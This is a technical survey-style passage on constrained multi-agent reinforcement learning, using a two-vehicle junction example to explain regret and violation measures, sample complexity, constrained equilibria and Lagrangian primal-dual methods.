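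Hoeffding's inequality gives the same margin for rare and common events, so the margin is wider than necessary when collisions are rare. HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues take the smaller of a Hoeffding margin and one that shrinks with the estimated variance. If 20 of 2,000 trials end in a collision, their formulas at $\delta = 0.05$ give margins of 0.033 and 0.008. The first gives a range for the collision probability that includes zero, while the second gives a range of 0.002 to 0.018.

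### The other agents move the boundary

So far the feasible set has been fixed, even if nobody knows it exactly. From the point of view of one agent among several, it also moves. Given its partner's $y$, vehicle 1 may go fast with probability at most

$$x_{\max} = \min\left\{1,\ \frac{0.1}{p\,y}\right\}.$$

With $p = 0.2$, the limit falls from 1 to 0.5 as $y$ rises from 0.5 to 1, so vehicle 1's policy can become infeasible even if it stays the same.

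Suppose vehicle 1 cannot see what its partner does and counts only its own fast crossings and the collisions among them. The collision rate it observes is $py$, which mixes the dynamics with the partner's policy. Over 1,000 fast crossings with $y = 0.5$, it has about 100 collisions, estimates the rate at 0.1 and concludes, correctly, that it may always go fast. The partner then switches to $y = 1$. After 100 more fast crossings, vehicle 1 has had about 120 collisions in 1,100, so its estimate has risen only to 0.109. That estimate implies that it may go fast 92% of the time, but the true limit is now 50%. The estimate looks precise because it uses 1,100 crossings, but 1,000 of them took place before the partner changed its policy.

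Forgetting old data helps with this but widens the confidence margin. If vehicle 1 uses only its last 100 fast crossings, the Hoeffding margin is 0.14, which is larger than the budget. *Near-Optimal $\sqrt{K}$-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) analyses this trade-off for an agent that never sees its opponent's actions. In one of its examples, the opponent causes no loss for most of the game and then a loss of 1 in every round. If the change comes after 900 of 1,000 rounds, the running average is only 0.1 at the end. The paper also cites a proof that no agent in this position can compete with the best fixed policy in hindsight unless its regret bound grows exponentially with episode length. These games have no constraints, so an agent that must also discover which policies are permitted is unlikely to do better.

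If vehicle 1 does see its partner's actions, it can estimate $p$ and $y$ separately. The old trials remain useful for estimating $p$, which doesn't change, but past actions only show what $y$ has been. Suppose both vehicles go fast half the time and both know that $p = 0.2$. Each can correctly conclude that it may always go fast as long as the other keeps going fast only half the time. If both then always go fast, the expected cost is 0.2.

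In the game that Ding and colleagues study, as in the cost-coupled games of Altman and colleagues, each player moves through its own states. The players' costs count towards a common budget $b$. The first player's permitted occupancy measures $q_1$ must satisfy

$$\langle q_1, g \rangle \le b - \langle q_2, h \rangle,$$

where $g$ and $h$ are the two cost functions and the angle brackets stand for the sum of occupancy times cost. If the budget is 10 and the second player uses 4, the first has 6 left; if the second player uses 7, it has 3. The second player's use depends on its transitions as well as its policy. The first player's feasible set thus depends on dynamics that never touch its own state.

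### Dynamics, costs and opponents

An agent may be unable to tell whether a policy is feasible because it lacks knowledge of the dynamics, the costs or the other agents. Each of these gaps needs a different remedy.

| Unknown | At the junction | Effect of collecting more data |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | the collision probability $p$ | the estimate improves, and it applies to every policy |
| Cost function | the damage that a collision causes | the estimate improves, usually faster |
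| Other agents' policies | the partner's $y$ | the estimate improves only while the partner stays the same |

Theorists often assume that the agent knows the costs. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári justify this in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (2022) by noting that rewards and costs are easier to learn than transitions and do not affect the leading terms of their bounds. For each state and action, the average cost is one number, whereas the transitions are a distribution over next states.

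Costs can also be unknown when there are no dynamics to learn. Maddux and Kamgarpour are motivated by unknown dynamics, but they model a repeated game in which each agent's constraint depends only on its own action and a publicly observed context, such as the weather. Each agent learns its constraint functions from noisy measurements, assuming that similar actions in similar contexts have similar costs. This model seems reasonable for a building's thermostat, one of their examples, but it leaves out the coupling at the junction, where the cost of going fast depends on the other vehicle.

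The hardest case is a cost function that changes arbitrarily from round to round. Ding and colleagues cite a 2009 result by Mannor and others showing that, in this case, no algorithm can guarantee that its average shortfall in reward and its average constraint violation both go to zero, even against a fixed opponent. Ding's group instead assumes that the costs vary randomly around fixed averages. *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (2026), which covers repeated choices without states, notes that methods for arbitrary constraints typically use only a fraction of the optimal reward as their benchmark. In a game, a partner that changes its policy can look exactly like a changing cost function to an agent that ignores the partner. Guarantees for several learners therefore usually need some assumption about how all of them learn.

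### Measuring regret and violation

An agent that starts without knowing the feasible set will probably make mistakes, and researchers count them in several ways. Let $\pi_k$ be the policy in episode $k$ of $K$, and let $\pi^*$ be the best feasible policy. *Regret* is the total reward lost by not using $\pi^*$ from the beginning:

$$\text{Regret}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big[V^{r}(\pi^*) - V^{r}(\pi_k)\big].$$

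If regret grows more slowly than $K$, the average loss per episode goes to zero. For example, regret proportional to $\sqrt{K}$ means an average loss proportional to $1/\sqrt{K}$. In games, the benchmark varies. Maddux and Kamgarpour compare an agent with the best fixed policy that satisfies its constraints, given the actions the other agents actually took.

For the constraint, write $[u]_+$ for $u$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Two sums are in common use:

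$$\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{K} \big(V^{c}(\pi_k) - \alpha\big)\Big]_+ \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big[V^{c}(\pi_k) - \alpha\big]_+.$$

Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, call a measure of constraint violation weak if unused budget in one episode cancels a violation in another, and strong if it does not.

Suppose both vehicles go fast in odd rounds and slow in even rounds. Their expected costs alternate between 0.2 and 0, against a budget of 0.1. Over 100 rounds, the first sum is $50 \times 0.1 - 50 \times 0.1 = 0$, even though the vehicles break the constraint every other round. The second sum is $50 \times 0.1 = 5$.

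The alternation looks even better when measured by regret. The vehicles alternate between earning 4 and 3, an average of 3.5, while the best feasible policy for vehicles that choose independently, $\pi^*$, earns about 3.09. Their weak regret over 100 rounds is therefore about $-41$. *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (2024) remarks that an agent can easily keep its weak regret low by collecting large rewards from policies that break the constraints. Strong regret counts only the rounds that earn less than $\pi^*$, and here it is about 4.3.

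This kind of alternation occurs in practice. Müller and colleagues explain that the standard Lagrangian algorithms oscillate around the solution, so their policies are right on average but not individually. Efroni and colleagues compared methods in 2020 and proved strong guarantees for those based on linear programs, but only weak ones for Lagrangian methods, which need less computation. Müller and colleagues gave the first guarantee that doesn't let errors in different episodes cancel for an efficient algorithm that updates the policy and the Lagrange multiplier together. The proven rate was slow, about $K^{0.93}$ according to *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization*, which aimed to improve it to $\sqrt{K}$.

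The appropriate sum depends on what the cost represents. If it is energy, using less today may make up for using too much yesterday. If it is collisions, being careful today does not help the people hit yesterday. The guarantee by Ding and colleagues for two competing players uses the sum that allows this kind of offsetting, while Maddux and Kamgarpour use the one that does not.

Even the strong sum permits violations. If it reaches 100 over 10,000 episodes, as many as 2,000 of them may exceed the budget by 0.05. Maddux and Kamgarpour call an algorithm "no-violation" if this sum divided by the number of rounds goes to zero, which is compatible with any number of violations early on. The strictest yardstick drops the sums and requires

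$$V^{c}(\pi_k) \le \alpha \quad \text{for every } k,$$

usually with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the whole of learning. Every policy that the agent uses must then be feasible, including the first, when it has no data. This is the requirement behind safe exploration.

### How much experience one agent needs

If an agent can practise in a simulator, mistakes during training matter less than the final policy. The relevant measure is then the *sample complexity*, the amount of experience that is enough to find, with high probability, a policy whose reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best feasible reward. *Relaxed feasibility* lets the final policy exceed the constraint's budget by up to $\varepsilon$, while *strict feasibility* does not let it exceed the budget at all.

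The strict version depends on the *Slater constant* $\zeta$, the gap between the budget and the lowest expected cost that any policy can reach. At the junction, always going slow has an expected cost of zero, so $\zeta = 0.1$.

For one agent with $S$ states and $A$ actions, and with constants and logarithms left out, the main results are as follows. (In the discounted setting, $1/(1-\gamma)$ plays the part of the episode length $H$.)

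| Result | Experience | Relaxed feasibility | Strict feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues | simulator samples | $S^2AH^3/\varepsilon^2$ | not covered |
| Vaswani and colleagues | simulator samples | $SA/\big((1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2\big)$ | $SA/\big((1-\gamma)^5\varepsilon^2\zeta^2\big)$ |
| Liu, Li and Yang | real episodes | $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ | $SAH^5/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$ |

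The last row comes from *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* by Liu, Li and Yang (2026). Their agent must reach states by acting, because it has no simulator that it can start from any state. Under relaxed feasibility, their bound and that of Vaswani and colleagues match the best possible rates for problems without constraints. In the analysis by HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, the number of samples grows only logarithmically with the number of constraints. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) finds the same dependence on $1/\varepsilon^2$ for an agent that maximises its long-run average reward.

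Strict feasibility requires more data than relaxed feasibility by a factor of $H^2/\zeta^2$, as a rough calculation shows. To be sure of meeting the budget $\alpha$ despite estimation errors, the agent aims for a tighter budget $\alpha - \Delta$. It can meet this budget by mixing the optimal policy with the safest one, with weight $\Delta/\zeta$ on the safest. Expected cost is linear in the occupancy measure, so the mixture's expected cost is at most $\alpha - \Delta$. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 at each step, mixing loses at most $H\Delta/\zeta$ in reward. To keep the loss below $\varepsilon$, the agent needs $\Delta \le \varepsilon\zeta/H$, and its estimates must be accurate to within $\Delta$. Substituting $\varepsilon\zeta/H$ for $\varepsilon$ in the relaxed bound $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ gives $SAH^5/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$.

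Vaswani and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same form, so the dependence on $\zeta$ is unavoidable when zero violation is required. At the junction, cutting the budget from 0.1 to 0.01 also cuts $\zeta$ from 0.1 to 0.01, which multiplies the strict bound by 100. The agent doesn't know $\zeta$ in advance, because it depends on the dynamics, but Vaswani and colleagues show that the agent can estimate it to within a factor of two by taking extra samples.

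These formulas describe how the need for data grows, but they are poor guides to how much a particular problem requires. HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues' bound, which is stated with its constants, comes to about seven billion samples for a single controller at the junction, with three states, four joint actions, two steps, rewards rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$. The bound is general, so it has to cover problems in which every transition is unknown. At the junction only $p$ is unknown, and by Hoeffding's inequality about 18,500 joint fast trials are enough to estimate it to within 0.01.

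If one controller learns for several agents, $A$ is the number of joint actions. When each vehicle can choose between two speeds, two vehicles have four joint actions, ten have 1,024 and twenty have more than a million. Separate learners avoid enumerating joint actions, but each agent's feasible set then changes as the others change their policies.

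## Equilibrium when agents restrict one another

A single agent with a budget looks for the best feasible policy. Agents with different rewards rarely have one policy that is best for all of them, so theorists look for an *equilibrium*, a joint policy that no agent gains by leaving on its own. In an ordinary Markov game, a product policy $\pi$ is a *Nash equilibrium* if no agent $i$ has a policy $\pi_i'$ with $V^{i}(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) > V^{i}(\pi)$. Budgets rule out some of these alternatives. A feasible product policy $\pi$ is a *constrained Nash equilibrium* if

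$$V^{i}(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) \le V^{i}(\pi) \quad \text{for every agent } i \text{ and every } \pi_i' \in \Pi_C^i(\pi_{-i}),$$

where $\Pi_C^i(\pi_{-i})$ contains the policies that agent $i$ may use given what the others do. A deviation therefore counts only if it keeps the constraints while the other agents carry on as before. Alatur and colleagues also use an approximate version, the $\varepsilon$-equilibrium, which is a feasible policy from which no permitted deviation gains more than $\varepsilon$.

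Agents that don't know the dynamics can't tell which deviations are feasible. After the 200 trials in the previous section, the vehicles could be confident only that policies with $xy \le 0.34$ were feasible. If each goes fast with probability 0.58, they are almost at that limit, and neither can be confident that going fast noticeably more often would be feasible. Under the true $p$, though, vehicle 1 could raise its probability to 0.86 and gain 0.21. The cautious policy is therefore feasible, but only an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium with $\varepsilon = 0.21$.

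The idea is much older than constrained reinforcement learning. Game theorists call it a *generalised Nash equilibrium*. *Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints* (Jordan and Kamgarpour, 2026) traces it to a 1952 paper by the economist Gérard Debreu. In Debreu's games each player may have different constraints, and in 1965 J. Ben Rosen studied the case in which all players share the same ones.

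### One's own constraints or everyone's

When agents share constraints, a deviation clearly has to satisfy them, but when each agent has its own, definitions of equilibrium differ on whose constraints a deviation must satisfy. Ni, Maddux and Kamgarpour (2025), in *On characterization and existence of constrained correlated equilibria in Markov games*, require a deviating agent to satisfy only its own constraints. As worded, the definition by Chen, Ma and Zhou (2022) in *Finding Correlated Equilibrium of Constrained Markov Game* requires a deviation to satisfy every agent's constraints.

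The difference matters at the junction if vehicle 2 is the motorcycle from earlier. The driver's constraint is then $xy \le 1/2$ and the rider's is $xy \le 1/6$. Suppose the driver goes fast with probability 0.4 and the rider with probability 5/12, which uses up the rider's budget. The driver would gain 0.15 by always going fast and would still be within budget, but the rider's expected cost would rise from 0.1 to 0.25, which exceeds the rider's budget. The original policy is therefore an equilibrium if a deviation must satisfy everyone's constraints, but not if it must satisfy only the deviating agent's own.

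Both definitions are valid. Counting only an agent's own constraints suits private concerns, such as how much battery charge a robot should keep. A safety rule imposed on the whole system is closer to the other definition, since a driver shouldn't be free to ignore the rider's risk.

### Who slows down at the junction

With the original shared budget, one can find every equilibrium by hand. The expected reward is $3 - x - y + 3xy$, so each unit of $x$ changes it by $3y - 1$. If $y$ is below 1/3, vehicle 1 does best by always going slow. If $y$ is above 1/3, it does best by going fast as often as the budget permits, with probability equal to the smaller of 1 and $1/(2y)$. If $y$ is exactly 1/3, its choice doesn't affect the reward. The same holds for vehicle 2 with $x$ and $y$ exchanged.

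Both vehicles going slow is therefore an equilibrium, and so is every pair with

$$xy = \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2} \le x \le 1.$$

On this curve, each vehicle would benefit from going fast more often, but the other's behaviour leaves it no budget for this. There is one other equilibrium, at $x = y = 1/3$, where the vehicles often mismatch and both are indifferent.

| $x$ | $y$ | Expected reward | Expected cost | Equilibrium without the budget? |
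|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | yes |
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 2.67 | 0.022 | yes |
| 1 | 0.5 | 3 | 0.1 | no |
| 0.8 | 0.625 | 3.075 | 0.1 | no |
| 0.707 | 0.707 | 3.09 | 0.1 | no |
| 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 0.1 | no |

Without the budget, the game has three equilibria: the first two in the table and one in which both vehicles always go fast, which earns 4. The budget removes the best of these and adds a curve of new ones.

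Neither the constraint nor the definition of equilibrium determines which vehicle must slow down. Vehicle 1 can always go fast while vehicle 2 does so half the time, or the reverse. This hardly matters while the reward is shared, because rewards along the curve only range from 3 to 3.09. But suppose each vehicle also earns a private 0.5 for going fast. Every point on the curve is still an equilibrium, but vehicle 1's payoff now rises along the curve as $x$ increases, while vehicle 2's falls. At $(1, 0.5)$, vehicle 1 earns 3.5 and vehicle 2 earns 3.25, and at $(0.5, 1)$ these payoffs are reversed. If two learners each tried to claim the budget first, the one that succeeded would have no reason to give any of it back.

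One way to choose among such equilibria is to require that all agents have the same Lagrange multiplier for the shared budget. In games with shared convex constraints, the generalised Nash equilibria that meet this requirement are called *variational equilibria*. *Convergence Rate of Payoff-based Generalized Nash Equilibrium Learning* (Tatarenko and Kamgarpour, 2024) studies them by adding a player who sets the multiplier. The equilibria of the enlarged game correspond to the variational equilibria of the original. When the constraints are linear and the agents' costs satisfy a strong form of convexity, exactly one variational equilibrium exists.

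The junction's feasible set is not convex, so these results don't cover it, but comparing the vehicles' multipliers still shows how the selection works. At $(0.8, 0.625)$, vehicle 1's multiplier is 7, meaning that it would gain 7 units of reward per extra unit of expected cost if the budget grew slightly. Vehicle 2's is 8.75. Of the points on the curve, only $x = y = 0.707$ gives the two vehicles the same multiplier, about 7.9.

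### When an equilibrium exists

In a potential game with shared constraints, it is easy to prove that an equilibrium exists. Alatur and colleagues take the feasible policy with the highest potential. If an agent could raise its own value through a permitted deviation, the deviation would raise the potential by the same amount, and the resulting policy would still be feasible. This contradicts the choice of policy, so the chosen policy is an equilibrium. The proof requires only that at least one feasible policy exists. At the junction, the chosen policy is $x = y = 0.707$.

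Without a potential, proving that an equilibrium exists requires stronger assumptions. Debreu's existence theorem for one-shot games requires that each player always has a permitted strategy, whatever the others do. Rosen's theorem doesn't, but it requires a shared feasible region that is jointly convex in all players' strategies. The junction satisfies Debreu's requirement, because a vehicle can always go slow, but not Rosen's. The points $(1, 0.5)$ and $(0.5, 1)$ are feasible, but their midpoint, $(0.75, 0.75)$, is not, because $xy = 0.56$ exceeds the limit.

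The standard theorem for constrained Markov games is due to Altman and Shwartz (2000). It assumes the *strong Slater condition*, which requires that each agent, whatever policies the others choose, has a policy that satisfies its own constraints with strict inequality.

1. Fix the other agents' policies. Agent $i$ then faces an ordinary constrained Markov decision process, and its best permitted replies solve a linear program over occupancy measures. These solutions form a convex set.
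2. Do the same for every agent. This assigns to each joint policy a set of joint replies, and a joint policy that belongs to its own set of replies is an equilibrium.
3. Apply Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which provides such a policy if the space is compact and convex, the sets of replies are non-empty and convex, and the assignment has a continuity property. Whenever a sequence of policies and a sequence of best replies to them both converge, the limit of the replies must be a best reply to the limit of the policies.

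The strong Slater condition is needed both to ensure that each agent has at least one permitted reply and to secure the continuity in the last step. Suppose a policy is permitted for agent $i$ given the others' current policies. Mixing in a little of the policy that the condition guarantees, which has room to spare, gives agent $i$ a policy strictly inside its limits. This mixed policy stays permitted if the others change their policies slightly, so the set of permitted replies can't suddenly grow when the others reach a particular policy.

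Jordan and Kamgarpour give an example of what can happen without slack. Two players choose numbers between 0 and 1, subject to

$$\left(x_1 - \tfrac12\right)\left(x_2 - \tfrac12\right) \ge 0.$$

Player 2 must choose at least 1/2 when $x_1$ is slightly above 1/2, but may choose anything when $x_1$ is exactly 1/2. A player 2 who prefers low numbers would therefore jump from 1/2 to 0 when $x_1$ reaches 1/2. The usual proof fails because of this jump, but the game may still have an equilibrium.

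Some games have no equilibrium. In an example by Ni and colleagues, two players each choose action 1 or 2, and both earn 1 if they play $(1,2)$ and nothing otherwise. Player 1 must ensure that $(1,1)$ has a probability of at least 1/2, and player 2 that $(1,2)$ has a probability of at least 1/3. Under every feasible policy, $(1,2)$ has a probability of at most 1/2. But player 2 can always switch to playing only 2, which raises the probability of $(1,2)$, and so player 2's expected reward, to at least 5/6. This deviation violates player 1's constraint, but it is permitted because it satisfies player 2's own. The strong Slater condition fails here because player 1 cannot meet its constraint once player 2 plays only 2.

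This example depends on counting only the deviating player's constraints. If everyone's constraints count, player 1 can always play 1 while player 2 splits its choices evenly, and neither can improve without violating a constraint. Ni and colleagues conclude that the strong Slater condition is necessary when players have separate constraints. The example shows only that an equilibrium isn't guaranteed without the condition, since some games that violate it still have equilibria.

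The condition is also strict. It fails, for example, if a third vehicle joins the junction and any two vehicles that go fast together collide with probability 0.2. If vehicles 1 and 2 always go fast, the expected cost is at least 0.2 whatever vehicle 3 does, so vehicle 3 has no permitted reply. An equilibrium still exists because the reward is shared, but the theorem of Altman and Shwartz no longer guarantees it.

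For one-shot games with shared constraints, Jordan and Kamgarpour replace both older requirements with two assumptions. The first is that, when the other players' strategies are fixed, a player's utility and every constraint function are concave in that player's own strategy (with constraints written as lower limits). The second is that, from any point on the boundary of the feasible region, each player can move strictly inside by changing only its own strategy. Under these assumptions, an equilibrium exists if any feasible strategy exists.

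The new theorem covers some oddly shaped feasible regions that Rosen's and Debreu's theorems do not. If the product in the example above must lie between two small *positive* numbers, the region splits into two curved bands, one where both players choose above 1/2 and one where both choose below. Rosen's theorem does not apply because the region is not convex, and Debreu's does not apply because a player whose opponent chooses exactly 1/2 has no permitted reply.

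The proof needs two changes to the usual argument. Kakutani's theorem requires a convex region, so Jordan and Kamgarpour use a later theorem for regions that can be shrunk continuously to a point within themselves, and show that each connected piece of the feasible region has this property. They also have the players reply in turn. If both vehicles start at 0.5 and reply simultaneously, both switch to always going fast and exceed the budget. If vehicle 1 replies first, it switches to always going fast, and vehicle 2 can then go no higher than 0.5.

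A single crossing is a one-shot game, so this theorem covers the junction. It doesn't cover Markov games in general, where an agent's policy affects both which states it reaches and what it does in them, and its value is usually not concave in its policy. Jordan and Kamgarpour leave that case to future work.

### Equilibria with a shared signal

Under a correlated policy, an agent deviates by changing what it does with the referee's recommendation. A *modification* $\phi_i$ gives, for each state and recommended action, the probabilities with which agent $i$ plays each of its actions instead. Write $\phi_i \circ \pi$ for the joint policy that results if agent $i$ uses $\phi_i$ and the others obey the referee. A feasible policy $\pi$ is a *constrained correlated equilibrium* if

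$$V^{i}(\phi_i \circ \pi) \le V^{i}(\pi)$$

for every agent $i$ and every $\phi_i$ such that $\phi_i \circ \pi$ keeps the constraints. For a product policy, this reduces to the constrained Nash equilibrium. At the junction, a referee who sends both vehicles fast half the time and both slow otherwise uses the whole budget and creates a correlated equilibrium: a vehicle that disobeys only causes a mismatch. (It earns 3.5, more than any of the Nash equilibria in the table.)

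Hakami and Dehghan earlier proposed a different definition, based on each agent's reward minus its weighted costs. Chen and colleagues object that this defines an equilibrium of an unconstrained game, because it doesn't require the policy or the deviations to be feasible.

Constraints also change which deviations one has to check. In an unconstrained game, it is enough to check *deterministic* modifications, which replace each recommended action with one fixed action. The value of a random modification is an average over deterministic ones, so at least one of them does at least as well. Chen and colleagues prove that checking deterministic modifications is not enough under constraints, because the best one may be forbidden while a random modification is allowed.

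For example, let both vehicles go fast with probability 0.6, independently. They earn 2.88, at an expected cost of 0.072. Vehicle 1 has four deterministic modifications:

| Vehicle 1's modification | Resulting $x$ | Expected reward | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| obey | 0.6 | 2.88 | 0.072 |
| always go slow | 0 | 2.40 | 0 |
| do the opposite | 0.4 | 2.72 | 0.048 |
| always go fast | 1 | 3.20 | 0.12 (forbidden) |

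None of the permitted deterministic modifications helps, so a test that considers only these would accept this policy as an equilibrium. But vehicle 1 could toss a coin whenever the referee tells it to go slow, and go fast on heads. It would then go fast with probability 0.8, which would raise the reward to 3.04 and keep the expected cost within budget, at 0.096.

Agents could also use modifications that depend on everything that has happened so far. Ni and colleagues show that for policies based on the current state and time step, it is enough to check random modifications that depend on the current state, time step and recommendation. Equivalently, an agent can choose at random among deterministic modifications of this kind, provided that the constraints only have to hold on average over this choice. In the example, vehicle 1 can choose between "obey" and "always go fast" with equal probability,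 which again gives $x = 0.8$.

This turns the search for an agent's best deviation into a linear program with one weight for each deterministic modification. The program is finite but can be enormous. For example, an agent with two actions, ten states and ten steps has $2^{200}$ deterministic modifications. Ni and colleagues use the program to prove that equilibria exist, and its size doesn't matter for that proof.

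Their theorem covers Markov games in which all agents share the same constraints. The proof is restricted to feasible policies. The occupancy measures of these policies form a convex set when there is a referee, but not when the agents must choose independently. The theorem replaces the strong Slater condition with a weaker one. At any policy that exactly exhausts a budget, each agent must be able to mix all its deterministic modifications, with positive weights, without breaking a constraint.

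Even this condition rules out some ordinary cases. Suppose there are three vehicles, and the referee sends vehicles 1 and 2 fast together half the time and always tells vehicle 3 to go slow. The expected cost is exactly 0.1. Any mixture in which vehicle 3 sometimes goes fast when told to go slow adds collisions, so the condition fails. Ni and colleagues leave open whether a similarly weakened condition would be enough for constrained Nash equilibria.

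In a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, an agent must decide whether to obey the referee before hearing its recommendation. If it opts out, it uses its own policy $\pi_i'$ while the others still follow their recommendations. Chen and colleagues discuss this notion only for unconstrained games. By analogy, the constrained version requires that the joint policy be feasible and that no agent can gain by opting out in a way that satisfies the constraints.

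At the junction without a budget, the coarse and ordinary versions coincide, because with only two actions "always go fast" and "go fast when told to go slow" have the same effect. With the budget, they can differ. Suppose the referee sends both vehicles fast with probability 0.45 and both slow with probability 0.25, and each of the two mismatches has probability 0.15. The expected reward is 3.15. Because its partner goes fast 60% of the time, a vehicle that opts out may go fast at most 83% of the time and would earn only 3.07, so neither vehicle gains by opting out. But a vehicle that hears its recommendation can go fast on a third of the occasions when it is told to go slow, which uses up the rest of the budget and gains about 0.017.

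### How hard equilibria are to compute

Computing a constrained Nash equilibrium is at least as hard as computing an ordinary one, because a game whose budgets never bind is an ordinary game. Finding even an approximate Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard in general. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution but no known fast method for finding it. Chen and colleagues say that such problems can't be solved in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps bounded by a power of the problem's size. Most researchers believe this, but nobody has proved it.

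Jordan and Kamgarpour cite a 1986 result by Witsenhausen that finding any feasible strategy can be NP-hard, even with two players and constraints that are linear in each player's strategy separately. Their algorithm for potential games therefore starts from a feasible strategy that the players already know. At the junction, always going slow would be feasible, but a power network may have no such obvious starting point.

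Two-player zero-sum games are tractable when each player's cost is convex in its own strategy, but Jordan and Kamgarpour report that this is no longer true if the players have different coupled constraints. If the players share the constraints and the feasible region is convex, the problem becomes tractable again.

Correlated equilibria are attractive in ordinary games because they are easy to compute. As Hakami and Dehghan note, they form a convex polytope, a region described by linear inequalities, so a mixture of two correlated equilibria is another one. Budgets can break this property. At the junction, $(1, 0.5)$ and $(0.5, 1)$ are both constrained equilibria. If the referee tosses a hidden coin to choose between them, the vehicles go fast together half the time, each goes fast alone a quarter of the time, and the reward is 3. Vehicle 1 can do better by going fast whenever the referee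 says slow, and going slow half the time when the referee says fast. The vehicles still go fast together half the time, so the expected cost stays at 0.1, but the reward rises to 3.125. The mixture is therefore not an equilibrium, and no single set of linear inequalities describes all the equilibria.

The literature seems to disagree about how hard it is to find one equilibrium, which may be easy even when describing all of them is not. Chen and colleagues claim that an approximate constrained correlated equilibrium can be found in polynomial time, using a number of samples proportional to $H^9SA^2/\varepsilon^4$, where $A$ is the size of the largest individual action set. Ni and colleagues, however, cite a 2025 paper by Bernasconi and others as showing that the computation is intractable when players have separate coupled constraints. The claims may be compatible, because Chen and colleagues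 assume a version of the strong Slater condition and accept approximate equilibria. For agents that share all their constraints, Ni and colleagues list tractability as an open question.

The difficulty also depends on what the constraint requires. For budgets that agents may not exceed at any time, *Anytime-Constrained Equilibria in Polynomial Time* rounds the accumulated costs and solves the resulting simpler game. This takes polynomial time, but the equilibria are only approximately feasible.

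## Lagrange multipliers and the duality gap

Most algorithms for constrained learning use a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ as the penalty per unit of cost and adjust it until the expected cost fits the budget, without determining which policies are feasible. This sacrifices no reward with one agent, but when several agents choose independently, the algorithm can target a reward that no feasible policy earns.

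### A price on collisions

For one shared cost with budget $\alpha$, the *Lagrangian* is

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = V^{r}(\pi) + \lambda\big(\alpha - V^{c}(\pi)\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0.$$

The agents pay $\lambda$ for each unit of expected cost above the budget and receive $\lambda$ for each unit they leave unused. Suppose that, once the agents have chosen a policy, an opponent sets the price to make $L$ as small as possible. If the policy breaks the budget, the opponent can push $L$ down without limit by raising the price. If the policy keeps the budget, the opponent can do no better than $\lambda = 0$, which leaves $L = V^{r}(\pi)$. The best the agents can do is therefore the value of the best feasible policy:

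$$P^* = \max_{\pi} \min_{\lambda \ge 0} L(\pi, \lambda).$$

Lagrangian methods reverse the order. They fix the price first and let the agents respond:

$$d(\lambda) = \max_{\pi} L(\pi, \lambda), \qquad D^* = \min_{\lambda \ge 0} d(\lambda).$$

The function $d$ is the *dual function*, and $D^*$ is the dual value. The term added to the reward is never negative for a feasible policy, so for every multiplier $\lambda$, $d(\lambda)$ is at least as large as the reward of any feasible policy. Therefore $D^* \ge P^*$. The *duality gap* is $\Delta = D^* - P^*$, and *strong duality* means that the gap is zero.

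*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) explains why solving the dual problem is attractive. The original problem isn't convex in the policy, but the dual function is always convex in the multipliers. It also has only one variable per constraint, so a fleet of a thousand vehicles with one shared budget has only one multiplier to find.

The standard *primal-dual* algorithm finds it by alternating two updates:

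1. Hold the price fixed and find a policy that maximises the expected total of $r - \lambda c$.
2. Hold the policy fixed and move the price in proportion to the violation: $\lambda \leftarrow \max\{0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(V^{c}(\pi) - \alpha)\}$, where $\eta$ is a step size.

At the junction, the price affects only the payoff for both vehicles going fast, which becomes $4 - 0.2\lambda$. With $\eta = 20$ and a starting price of zero, the first rounds go as follows:

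| Round | Price | Both fast, after charges | Best joint action | Expected cost | Next price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4.0 | both fast | 0.2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 3.6 | both fast | 0.2 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 3.2 | both fast | 0.2 | 6 |
| 4 | 6 | 2.8 | both slow | 0 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | 3.2 | both fast | 0.2 | 6 |

From round 3 onwards, the multiplier alternates between 4 and 6. A smaller step size would keep it closer to 5, but the best joint action would still switch whenever the multiplier crossed 5. This switching produces the same alternation between fast and slow rounds that had a violation of 0 on the weak measure and 5 on the strong one.

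### What the agents need to know

Neither update requires a model of the dynamics. The policy update is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with a modified reward, which the agents can solve from samples. For the multiplier update, they run the current policy and average the costs. If both vehicles go fast 500 times and collide 104 times, the estimated cost is 0.208, and the multiplier rises by 2.16 instead of 2. Projection, by contrast, requires knowing the boundary of the feasible set, which depends on $p$.

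The multiplier $\lambda$ at which the vehicles switch also depends on $p$. Going fast together gives a reward of $4 - p\lambda$ after the penalty and going slow gives 3, so the two are equal at $\lambda = 1/p$. This value is 5 with $p = 0.2$ and would be 2.5 with $p = 0.4$. In either case, the algorithm moves $\lambda$ towards the right value without estimating $p$.

Implementations seldom optimize the policy fully before they update the multiplier. Paternain and colleagues describe the usual arrangement, in which the policy changes on a faster timescale than the multiplier, so that each multiplier update is based on a policy that has nearly converged. This method spares the designer from choosing penalty weights by hand, which they consider as hard as the learning problem itself.

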